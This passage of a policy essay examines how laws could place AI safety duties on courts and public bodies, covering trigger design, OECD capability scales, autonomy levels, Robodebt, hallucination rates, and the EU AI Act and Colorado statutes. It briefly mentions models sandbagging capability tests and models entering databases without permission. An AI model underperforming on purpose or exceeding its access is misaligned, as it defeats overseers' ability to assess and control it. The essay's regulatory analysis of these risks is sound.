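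A rule's effect also depends on how much safety there would be without it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule can backfire only if the floor it sets is below the level of safety that the companies would reach anyway. Courts face little commercial pressure to use good tools, so this level is probably low for them, and even a modest standard may exceed it. A single statewide standard could still be above current practice in one county and below it in another. Legislators who only write existing good practice into law would be most at risk of setting a floor that is too weak.

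The least plausible assumption is that safety is a single number and that either company's contribution can replace the other's. For example, a clerk can make up for missing page links by reading longer, but can't make up for a hidden weakness in the model.

A developer can't count on a court to fill a gap it can't fill, so the incentive to do less on safety may be weaker than in the game. But a court could also meet its floor on the errors it can count while the developer did less about errors that nobody downstream could see. Safety would then fall without changing the number the regulator was watching.

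### What would show the effect in practice

Both papers are theoretical and contain no data from real markets. Laufer and colleagues chose a formal model partly because they thought testing each regulatory option empirically would be prohibitively difficult. Follow-up work includes *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), which extends the game, with the same two players, to rules on how open a developer's model must be.

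A narrower test might be feasible for a product sold mainly to courts. Researchers would need a fixed set of old case files and two states, only one of which put a duty on its courts. Before and after the duty took effect, they would run the files through the version of the tool shipped in each state, then count the errors in its summaries both before and after clerks checked them. If the shipped product got worse but the checked summaries got better, the vendor would have shifted work to the courts without lowering safety overall. The duty would have backfired if the checked summaries got worse too.

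The test has to compare states because models keep improving, so a vendor could cut its safety work in half and still ship a better product than last year's. The test would miss any response by the developer, which sells the same model in both states and gets little of its business from one state's courts. The developer is more likely to respond by reducing safety if a rule covers a large part of its market, such as all hospitals or all banks. Researchers could then check whether it dropped outside audits or reduced its testing for that field, if it disclosed enough.

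## What should switch the safeguards on

The county court that buys a bail tool may also use software to book courtrooms, and few people would want an outside assessor to study the booking software. A law that puts safety duties on courts therefore needs a trigger, a rule for when the duties start. Lawmakers could base the trigger on the decision the court uses the tool for, what the tool can do, how much the court lets it do alone, or how much computing power the developer used to train its model.

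### Four things a law could measure

A use trigger depends on the decision at stake, such as detention. The court can report this without technical knowledge, and a regulator can check the report against the court's procedures. The European Union and Colorado both rely on such triggers. The easiest way to avoid the trigger is to understate the tool's role. A vendor can sell "case preparation" instead of "risk assessment", and the court can record that the judge decided and the tool only helped. A tool's use can also change without any intent to avoid a duty. A judge who can type questions into a summarizing tool can ask it whether to release the defendant, while the court's paperwork still lists a tool for summaries.

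A compute trigger counts the arithmetic operations used to train the model, as the New York and EU laws on developers do. Only the developer can easily supply the number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend compute as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training starts, but they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that its link to capability changes as training becomes more efficient. A developer can also stay under the threshold and still improve its model by letting it work longer on each question or connecting it to better software and data. Wang cites research by Goemans and colleagues on gains of this kind. The more basic defect for a court is that two tools built on the same model get the same number, even if one books rooms and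 the other recommends detention.

A capability trigger depends on test results. The developer tests the model, and the vendor, an outside tester or the court could test the finished tool. Koessler and colleagues would make capability the main trigger for now because they find it a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. However, they have in mind a developer deciding whether to train or release a model. A vendor that wants a low score can test with plain prompts and no extra software. The model may also perform below its ability in a test, which is known as sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists this among the worries about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Buyers can also avoid the trigger by choosing a weaker tool that makes more mistakes.

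An authority trigger depends on whether the tool may draft, recommend, decide or act. The court sets this, and a regulator can check most of it in the software's permissions. But the court can make the tool's authority look low on paper by having a person sign the final decision. A judge who accepts 98 of every 100 recommendations may have handed the decision to the tool, or the tool may simply be good, so a regulator would need to look at the disputed cases as well as the acceptance rate.

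Koessler and colleagues would ideally use the risk itself as the trigger. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But they think estimates of the risk from advanced AI are still too unreliable to use this way. A court can at least count its tool's common errors, but it can't find out how many of the people it detained would have come back for trial if released.

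### The OECD's capability scales

A law based on capability would need a scale that someone outside the industry maintains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has built nine, called the AI Capability Indicators. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything the matching human ability includes (level 5). According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts use their judgment where no good test exists.

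The ratings appear in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* and describe the state of the art in November 2024.

| Scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

If a law required courts to have an outside assessor once AI reached level 4 in language, a court using a ten-year-old dictation program would acquire the duty on the same day as a court using the newest model. This is because the OECD's ratings describe the best AI available anywhere, and the OECD notes that any specific system may lack some aspects of the capability.

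The definitions are also too loose for a statute. In one chapter, a rating means that AI can reliably perform all aspects of a capability up to that level, while the other chapter requires only most of them. This difference decided the language rating, because the OECD's experts put language models at the bottom edge of level 3 for meeting most of the level's other requirements, even though the models invented facts and reasoned poorly. The scales are also inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. The knowledge scale puts this at level 5, while the metacognition scale has AI critically evaluating its own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that later versions may need to make the scales consistent.

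The ratings are also old. The experts assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o and a preview of its o1 model. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026, but no newer ratings appear to have followed. A court buying a tool today would be relying on a judgment about models that developers have replaced several times.

The OECD mainly uses the indicators to study work. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, compares the ratings with what each occupation requires. It finds AI closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of jobs that need contextual judgment and responsibility. Courthouses employ people in both kinds of job. The indicators could still help legislators, because a law could require a review of its safeguards whenever a rating rises, without changing any court's duties until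 the review is finished.

### Levels of autonomy

The second candidate applies to individual tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines the autonomy of an agent (an AI system that can take actions) as the extent to which it is designed to work without its user. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role.

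1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work.
4. As an *approver*, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
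5. As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on the software and data an agent can access. A calculator that runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency. In a court, autonomy corresponds to the tool's authority level, and agency corresponds to the list of databases it may open.

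Under the essay's proposal, a government agency, nonprofit or company would issue "autonomy certificates". The agent's developer would submit the agent and evidence that it operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher, and the certifier would test it. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, software and setting, and a change to any of them would require renewal.

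The test would start with the agent working alone on a set of tasks. If it reached a pass mark, the tester would rate it level 5. If not, the tester would repeat the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passed. The rating would partly measure capability, which the essay treats as separate from autonomy. An agent that always stops for approval would fail the round without a user, but one that asks only when it is stuck could get a higher rating just because it runs on a better model and gets stuck less often. The rating would also depend on the pass mark. An agent might be rated level 5 if the pass mark were 80 percent, but the same agent might need a collaborator if it were 99 percent.

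These levels would make a better legal trigger than the OECD's, because they describe a particular tool in a particular setting. The essay presents the certificates and the test only as early proposals, and it leaves the choice of level to the agent's developer. A law for courts would also have to regulate the court's choice, since a court can turn an approver into an observer by giving clerks too many approvals to read. The essay treats this rubber-stamping as an open problem and notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

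Transport law already ties duties to autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points to drones, which face stricter certification, operator training and operating controls when they fly more autonomously in more populated places. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The think tank interface argues that responsibility for AI agents should likewise move towards developers as users lose control.

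This seems to count against giving a court more duties as its tool gains more authority. But a passenger doesn't decide how the car drives, whereas the court decides whether the tool may file an order. The vendor could reasonably take on more liability for the tool's errors at higher levels of authority, while the court kept the duty to justify the level it chose.

### Harm from simple systems

Two of the worst failures of automated government involved software that would score close to the bottom of any capability scale.

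From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly gave income for longer periods. The software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The software would calculate an average of A$800 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it would find an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200 that the person did not owe.

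Officials had previously checked such mismatches, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with records from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid about A$751 million in total.

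The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes a risk model that the authority used from 2013 to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on past applications and gave each new one a score, which was raised if the applicant was not a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the high-scoring cases by hand without being told why the model had picked them. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

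A capability trigger would have missed both Robodebt and the Dutch model. An authority trigger would have caught Robodebt, which sent out claims with hardly any human checking, but might have missed the Dutch model, because an official made each decision. A use trigger would have caught both, provided the law covered more than AI, since Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26 hardly counts as AI.

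The software also caused only part of the damage. The Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule would have ruined families however their files were chosen, and officials pursued some parents without using the model. In Australia, a royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. Testing the averaging method on a few hundred old cases with payslips would have exposed the false debts, but this would have helped only if officials had been obliged to act on the result.

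### Capable models that guess

The other difficulty for a capability trigger is that capable models are not always the most reliable. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. A model can answer correctly, partially or wrongly, or decline to answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

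Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 percent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, or more than half of those it could not answer correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second on accuracy, that share was 59 percent in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October. It is only 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8 percent for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

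A tool that rarely guesses can be safer for a court even if it answers fewer questions correctly. Suppose one tool answers 79 percent of questions correctly, gets 12 percent wrong and leaves 9 percent blank. Another answers 60 percent correctly, gets 2 percent wrong and leaves 38 percent blank. The second creates much more work, but a clerk can see a blank and look up the answer, whereas a confident wrong answer looks like a correct one.

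A general capability score barely reflects this difference. In the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, accuracy on these questions counts for 10 percent and not guessing for 5 percent. A model could go from never guessing to always guessing and lose five points out of 100. A court rule that used such an index to trigger safeguards would cover the more capable tool but might miss the one that guesses more.

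The rates don't show how often a court summary would be wrong, because the test measures how well models recall facts, while a court tool reads a file. They do show that leading models differ widely in what they do when they lack the answer, which matters because bail files often have gaps. A lawmaker also can't simply write a rate into a statute, because scores can change when the test does. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

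### One court tool in four steps

The county court's tool could have taken on its role gradually. The court first buys it to transcribe hearings. A year later the vendor adds summaries of case files, then draft orders for the judge to edit, and finally bail recommendations. The table below illustrates how safeguards might depend on both capability and authority level, and doesn't come from any law or proposal. Each cell also includes the safeguards above it and to its left.

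| What the tool can do | It drafts for staff | It recommends to a judge | It acts unless someone stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies what it hears or reads, such as a transcript | Keep the recording and correct errors on request | Check a sample every month | Let both sides challenge the result before it takes effect |
| Writes from a file that staff can check, such as a summary or draft order | Test it on past files, link each statement to its page, and give clerks time to read | Show the defense the recommendation, and plant errors to see how many staff catch | Allow only steps the court can undo, such as moving a hearing, and keep a log and an off-switch |
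| Reaches conclusions that staff can't retrace, such as a prediction from thousands of old cases | Hire an outside assessor before use and track what happens to defendants | Have the judge write down a view before seeing the tool's | Do not use it for detention |

Transcription belongs in the top left cell and summaries in the one below it. A draft order starts in the same cell as a summary, because a clerk or judge is supposed to finish it. But if the judge signs nearly every draft unchanged, the tool is in effect recommending a decision, and the safeguards in the middle column should apply. The court could commit in advance to treating drafts as recommendations once a set share of them are signed without edits, such as 90 percent over three months.

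A bail recommendation could belong in the second or third row. If the tool applies a published checklist, such as one that adds a point for each missed court date, it belongs in the second row because a clerk can redo the sum. If it compares the defendant with thousands of others in a way that nobody at the court can follow, it belongs in the third. Both tools have the same use, so a rule based on use alone would treat them alike.

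The table would also put Robodebt in the top right cell, where safeguards are weak, because the system copied figures and did simple arithmetic, even though it demanded billions from the poor. A law would therefore also need a minimum based on use, for example that no tool may help detain people or take their money until the institution has tested it on past cases. Toh and Jain combine their criteria in a similar way, though their scheme governs who may have access to a model. They place a system in the highest tier that any one criterion indicates, and a declared purpose can never lower the tier. This makes evasion harder, because a vendor would have to keep every measure low, but it also brings more harmless tools under the rules.

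### A new model in the same product

The court may not know that its tool has changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at a 20 percent lower price. It also released a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that this model matched GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A vendor using GPT-6 Astra could therefore cut most of its model bill by changing a setting. The product's name and contract would stay the same, and the court would make no new purchase.

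A new model can be better overall and worse at some things. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index, and that its hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 percent. But it did worse than Sol on a test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations.

Suppose the court tested the original tool on 300 old files by asking for each defendant's last conviction. The tool got 264 right and 6 wrong, and left 30 blank because the records were unclear. The vendor then changes the model, and the new one gets 285 right and 11 wrong, and leaves 4 blank. Accuracy rises from 88 to 95 percent, which the vendor could truthfully advertise. But 11 summaries now give the wrong conviction, up from 6, and clerks who had learned to look for blanks will have fewer to prompt them to check the file.

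This change would not set off a use trigger, since the court still uses the tool for bail, or an authority trigger, since the permissions are the same. A compute trigger could even switch safeguards off if the cheaper model took less computing power to train. The court should have to test the tool again whenever the vendor gives notice of a new model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows a faster renewal for minor updates, but it is hard to tell in advance which updates are minor. Even a change in how much effort the vendor sets a model to spend on each question can matter. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 4 percent at medium effort, and in October it reported 11 percent at high effort. A court can better judge whether an update is minor by testing the updated model on the court's own files.

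One court could afford to repeat the test. At ten minutes a file and $30 an hour, a round of 300 files costs $1,500, so testing a new model every two months would cost $9,000 a year. A state could lower this cost by running one shared test and having each court test a smaller sample of its own files. The contract could also let a court stay on the old model until the test is finished, but only while the developer keeps that model available.

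### Where capability is the right trigger

For most of a court's work, how it uses an AI system and how much authority it gives that system predict the danger better than the model's capability does. Capability matters most where it undermines the safeguards that use and authority switch on.

The clearest case for switching on the safeguards is when staff can no longer check the AI's output. Human review works on a summary because a clerk can compare it with the file. It works less well on a draft order with a subtle legal argument, and hardly at all on a prediction drawn from thousands of cases. Once staff can't check the output, requiring a person to approve each result adds little safety, and the court needs outside testing and records of outcomes instead. The court can find out when this happens by planting errors and measuring what share of them clerks catch. If clerks catch 90 percent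 in summaries but 30 percent in draft orders, the safeguards for draft orders should change, however the model is rated.

Capability also matters when the tool can act by itself, because limits on its authority only work if it stays within them. Models have already entered databases without permission, so an update could give a tool with read-only access the ability to get around that restriction. A county can't test for this, so its own duty would be to cut off the tool's access to live records until the developer or an independent body has tested for it.

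The last case is a general-purpose tool that can do much more than the court bought it for. A summarizing tool with a chat window, for example, can advise a judge on bail, and a tired judge will probably ask it to eventually. If the trigger is what the tool can do, the court would have to either block such questions or put the safeguards for bail recommendations in place before anyone asks one. It wouldn't have to do this for a transcription program, which can't give such advice.

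## What EU and Colorado law ask of deployers

The European Union and Colorado have both placed duties on institutions that use AI, and those duties depend on the kind of decision the AI helps to make. Colorado's main duties start on January 1, 2027, and the EU's on December 2, 2027.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a risky tool between a "provider", which develops the tool and offers it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it. If the county court with the bail tool were in the EU, the vendor would be the provider and the court the deployer.

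### How a use becomes high-risk

Most of the deployer's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, includes Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, choosing the level of education a student can enter, and detecting cheating in tests. In justice, they include helping a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. In elections, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to influence the result or how people vote. The list also covers AI used to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits, though probably not software as simple as Robodebt's.

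Article 6 exempts some tools on the list because they pose no significant risk. A tool can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their behavior or characteristics, never qualifies. The vendor judges whether its own tool is exempt, and must document its reasons and register the tool. A national authority can ask to see the documentation.

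The vendor therefore makes the initial judgment on whether the court has any duties. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May, about three months after the act's deadline. They were still a draft in September, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

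The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also gives worked examples, which show roughly where the court's tool would become high-risk as its role grew. Software that transcribes hearings is outside the high-risk list, even though the transcript goes into the file and a mistake in it could affect someone's rights. It could become high-risk if it also summarizes the hearing or selects the key arguments. A program that arranges the evidence by date and finds passages in it is outside the list too, because it draws no conclusions. A bail summary falls between these examples. A plain list of past court dates would probably not be high-risk, but a summary that picks out what matters for release might be.

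Under the EU AI Act, using AI to draft judgments is high-risk, so using it to draft bail orders presumably is too. An AI recommendation to detain would also be high-risk, and if it relied on a prediction of how the defendant will behave, it would count as profiling and could not be exempt. Article 5 bans tools that use profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

The Commission also assesses a product as a whole, so a vendor can't gain an exemption by describing each part as harmless. Its example is a product for repetitive cases that extracts the facts, finds similar decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The fact extraction might be exempt if sold separately.

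Some of the distinctions for schools are harder to defend. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, software that watches everyone in an online exam for signs of cheating is high-risk, but software that a human supervisor runs on one student to confirm a suspicion is exempt because it improves on something the supervisor has already done. The exempt software's report can still lead to a formal investigation, and a student wrongly accused because of it has the same complaint as one wrongly accused by the high-risk software.

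The election entry covers attempts to sway voters, so it misses most of what an election office does. It treats an app that matches voters to parties as high-risk, but not a ballot scanner or an election authority's neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote. If that chatbot gave out the wrong closing time for the polls, the office would not have broken any of the high-risk rules.

The Commission can add uses within the eight areas. Article 7 lists the criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and whether those affected can realistically opt out. These criteria closely fit a bail court. None of the eleven criteria measures the tool's capability.

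### What Article 26 requires of the court

Once the bail tool is high-risk, the court must use it according to the vendor's instructions. Article 13 requires them to include the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy the vendor found in testing, circumstances that could lead to harm and, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups. If the vendor built the tool for adult defendants and the instructions limit it to them, the court can't use it in a case against a 17-year-old.

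The court must assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The vendor must design the tool so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the tool and stop it. Article 14 requires oversight that matches the tool's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. This is the closest the act comes to safeguards that tighten as a tool gains authority, but the act defines no levels. It also leaves the court free to organize its own staff. A court that allowed a clerk thirty seconds per file would arguably be denying the clerk the necessary support, but the act sets no minimum time.

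If the court controls the tool's input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, for example by supplying up-to-date criminal records. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs the tool generates automatically for at least six months. A defendant who discovers a mistake a year later may find that the log has been deleted, so a careful court would keep logs for as long as its cases last.

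If the court has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the national authority. It must also report serious incidents. The vendor may therefore learn of a recurring error that a clerk finds, but Article 26 does not require the court to warn the other courts that use the tool.

Public bodies have an extra duty that is easy to check. The court may use a high-risk tool only after confirming that it appears in the EU database. The court must also tell defendants that it is using the tool in their cases. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the tool's role in decisions that significantly affect them.

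Article 26 does not require the court to test the tool on its own past files before using it. The vendor must test the product before selling it, and the court must monitor it afterwards. A weakness that appears only with this court's records could therefore affect defendants before anyone notices.

These duties seem less likely to backfire than a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the court, because most of them are tasks, such as overseeing, monitoring and keeping logs, and the vendor has duties too.

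### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to study a high-risk tool's effects on people's rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

For the bail tool, the court would first describe its bail procedure and how the tool fits into it. It would state how long and how often it expected to use the tool, for instance at 5,000 hearings a year for three years. It would identify who could be affected and the specific risks to them, such as jail for a defendant whose summary lists someone else's conviction. Finally, it would explain how staff would oversee the tool and what the court would do if the harm happened, including how a defendant could complain.

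The court sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale, but Article 27 doesn't make the court wait for approval. The article also sets no level of risk at which the court must abandon the tool. The assessment can improve a decision if officials take it seriously, for example by making them decide who handles complaints before any arrive. But a court that had already decided to use the tool could complete the assessment as a formality.

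In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. This saves work, but a reused assessment can't cover local details, such as who will read the summaries and how the court will correct an error, and much of the value comes from those details.

Article 27 is also loose about changes. The court must update its assessment if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed or gone out of date. If the vendor changed the model in a way that changed the risks, the court would have to notice before it had to update anything, and the article doesn't require new testing to detect such changes.

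### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes on a provider's duties, which include testing the system, managing its risks and writing its technical documentation.

An institution could fall into the third case without realizing it. Suppose the court buys a general-purpose assistant for writing letters, and the presiding judge then tells staff to use it to recommend who should get bail, which the vendor never offered it for. The court has changed its purpose and could now have all the duties of a vendor of bail software, with no engineers to carry them out. It is less clear whether this applies when one judge asks the assistant for bail advice without telling anyone, because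 the act refers to modifying the intended purpose, and a single question may not amount to that.

The original provider normally has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But a provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general assistants have a strong reason to include this restriction in their terms. A court that ignored it would take on a provider's duties without a right to the vendor's help.

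This gives Article 25 some of the effect of a capability trigger. It imposes heavy duties on an institution that starts using a previously unused ability of the assistant in a high-risk decision, though it does not measure what the assistant can do.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and moved the date to December 2, 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. According to the regulation, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

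The rules generally apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before the new date. If a vendor sells a bail tool to one court in November 2027, another court could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

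The Omnibus left Article 26 and Annex III alone, but it changed the duties around them:

- Deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. This duty already applies, and to tools that are not high-risk as well.
- Deployers may, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to look for bias in a tool. They have no duty to look.
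- The EU's AI Office must write a questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment, and deployers can reuse parts of an assessment they have already written under data protection law.
- The Commission must publish guidelines on Article 26 and pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others.

The first change matters most for a small court. A court whose clerk has watched a training video but can't recognize a typical error might now meet the general rule on AI knowledge. It would not meet Article 26, which still requires competent people to oversee a high-risk tool.

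### Colorado's first act

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which required AI developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of an AI system. The law covered decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, lending, education, health care and essential government services. Its definition of "developer" included vendors that build products for such decisions as well as companies that train models.

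Developers had to give deployers information about the system's data, limits and risks. Most deployers had to run a risk management program and write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. They also had to notify people, explain unfavorable decisions, and offer a chance to correct the data and to appeal to a human where technically feasible. The 90-day rule mattered most for tools that change, because a major update would have required a new assessment even if the institution had noticed nothing wrong.

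None of this took effect. Business groups objected to the risk management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since it was signed. In 2025 they postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

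xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged the act in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a judge temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the old act over the summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original would have applied.

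### The act that replaced it

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the general duty of care and the duties to write an impact assessment and run a risk management program, but it keeps most of the rights of people affected by a decision. The act covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The technology need not be AI, as long as it processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that helps someone make a decision, so Robodebt's averaging would probably have qualified.

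A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and to tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and data sources. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's answer. These requirements for human review are more demanding than Article 26's, but the deployer must meet them only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that is hard to apply to a welfare office.

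The new act does more than the EU's to address silent updates. Vendors must notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to materially affect the tool's results. The definition includes changes to the model's parameters and default settings, so a vendor that quietly switched to a cheaper model would often have to tell its customers. Deployers must keep records for three years but have no duty to test the updated tool.

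The act also voids any contract clause that makes a deployer cover the vendor's liability for the vendor's own part in unlawful discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this change. The rule would help a school district that has to accept a vendor's standard terms, but the vendor keeps its contractual protection if it supplied the required documents and the district used the tool for a purpose the vendor did not intend.

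Colorado's act does not cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for these decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. As in the EU, a vendor can limit its duties by prohibiting certain uses in writing.

It is uncertain how far the act binds public institutions. A deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado", and the act does not define "person". Legislators evidently had some public bodies in mind, because they included government benefits among the seven fields and let schools comply through existing student-records procedures, including a district's own appeal process. A benefits agency could still argue that it does not do business. The seven fields do not include bail and other court decisions or running elections.

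The table below compares the two laws, using the Commission's examples and Colorado's definitions.

| What the tool does | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes court hearings | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Recommends release or detention | High-risk | Probably not covered |
| Scans and counts ballots | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Recommends which students to admit | High-risk | Covered |
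| Proposes exam grades | High-risk if they count towards a final evaluation | Unclear; depends on whether the grade affects an education opportunity |
| Decides who qualifies for public benefits | High-risk | Covered if the agency counts as a deployer |

The act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. When Polis signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay that date.

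### The deployer's dependence on the vendor

Under both laws, the deployer depends on what the vendor writes. In the EU, the vendor's instructions shape how the court uses and monitors the tool, and which risks and forms of oversight its impact assessment describes. In Colorado, a school must disclose a tool's version and data sources only to the extent that the vendor has supplied them. If a vendor overstates its tool's accuracy, every institution that buys the tool may repeat the mistake in its own paperwork.

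The original developer of the model is further removed from the deployer than the vendor is. The EU act requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information and access the vendor will get. Colorado's act covers a component maker only if it designed or sold the component for such decisions, and exempts it if it does not know its component is in the tool. A developer whose general model ends up in an admissions product may owe the vendor nothing under that act.

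Neither law requires an institution to check the vendor's figures by running the tool on past cases. A college, for example, could comply with either law without comparing the tool's recommendations with last year's admissions files.

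## Government agencies and courts

US federal agencies must test a risky AI tool before using it, a duty that the EU and Colorado laws leave out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set this duty in its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo binds only the federal executive branch, so it doesn't cover federal courts, state agencies or county courts.

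M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of its content. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, industry and academics.

### The "principal basis" test

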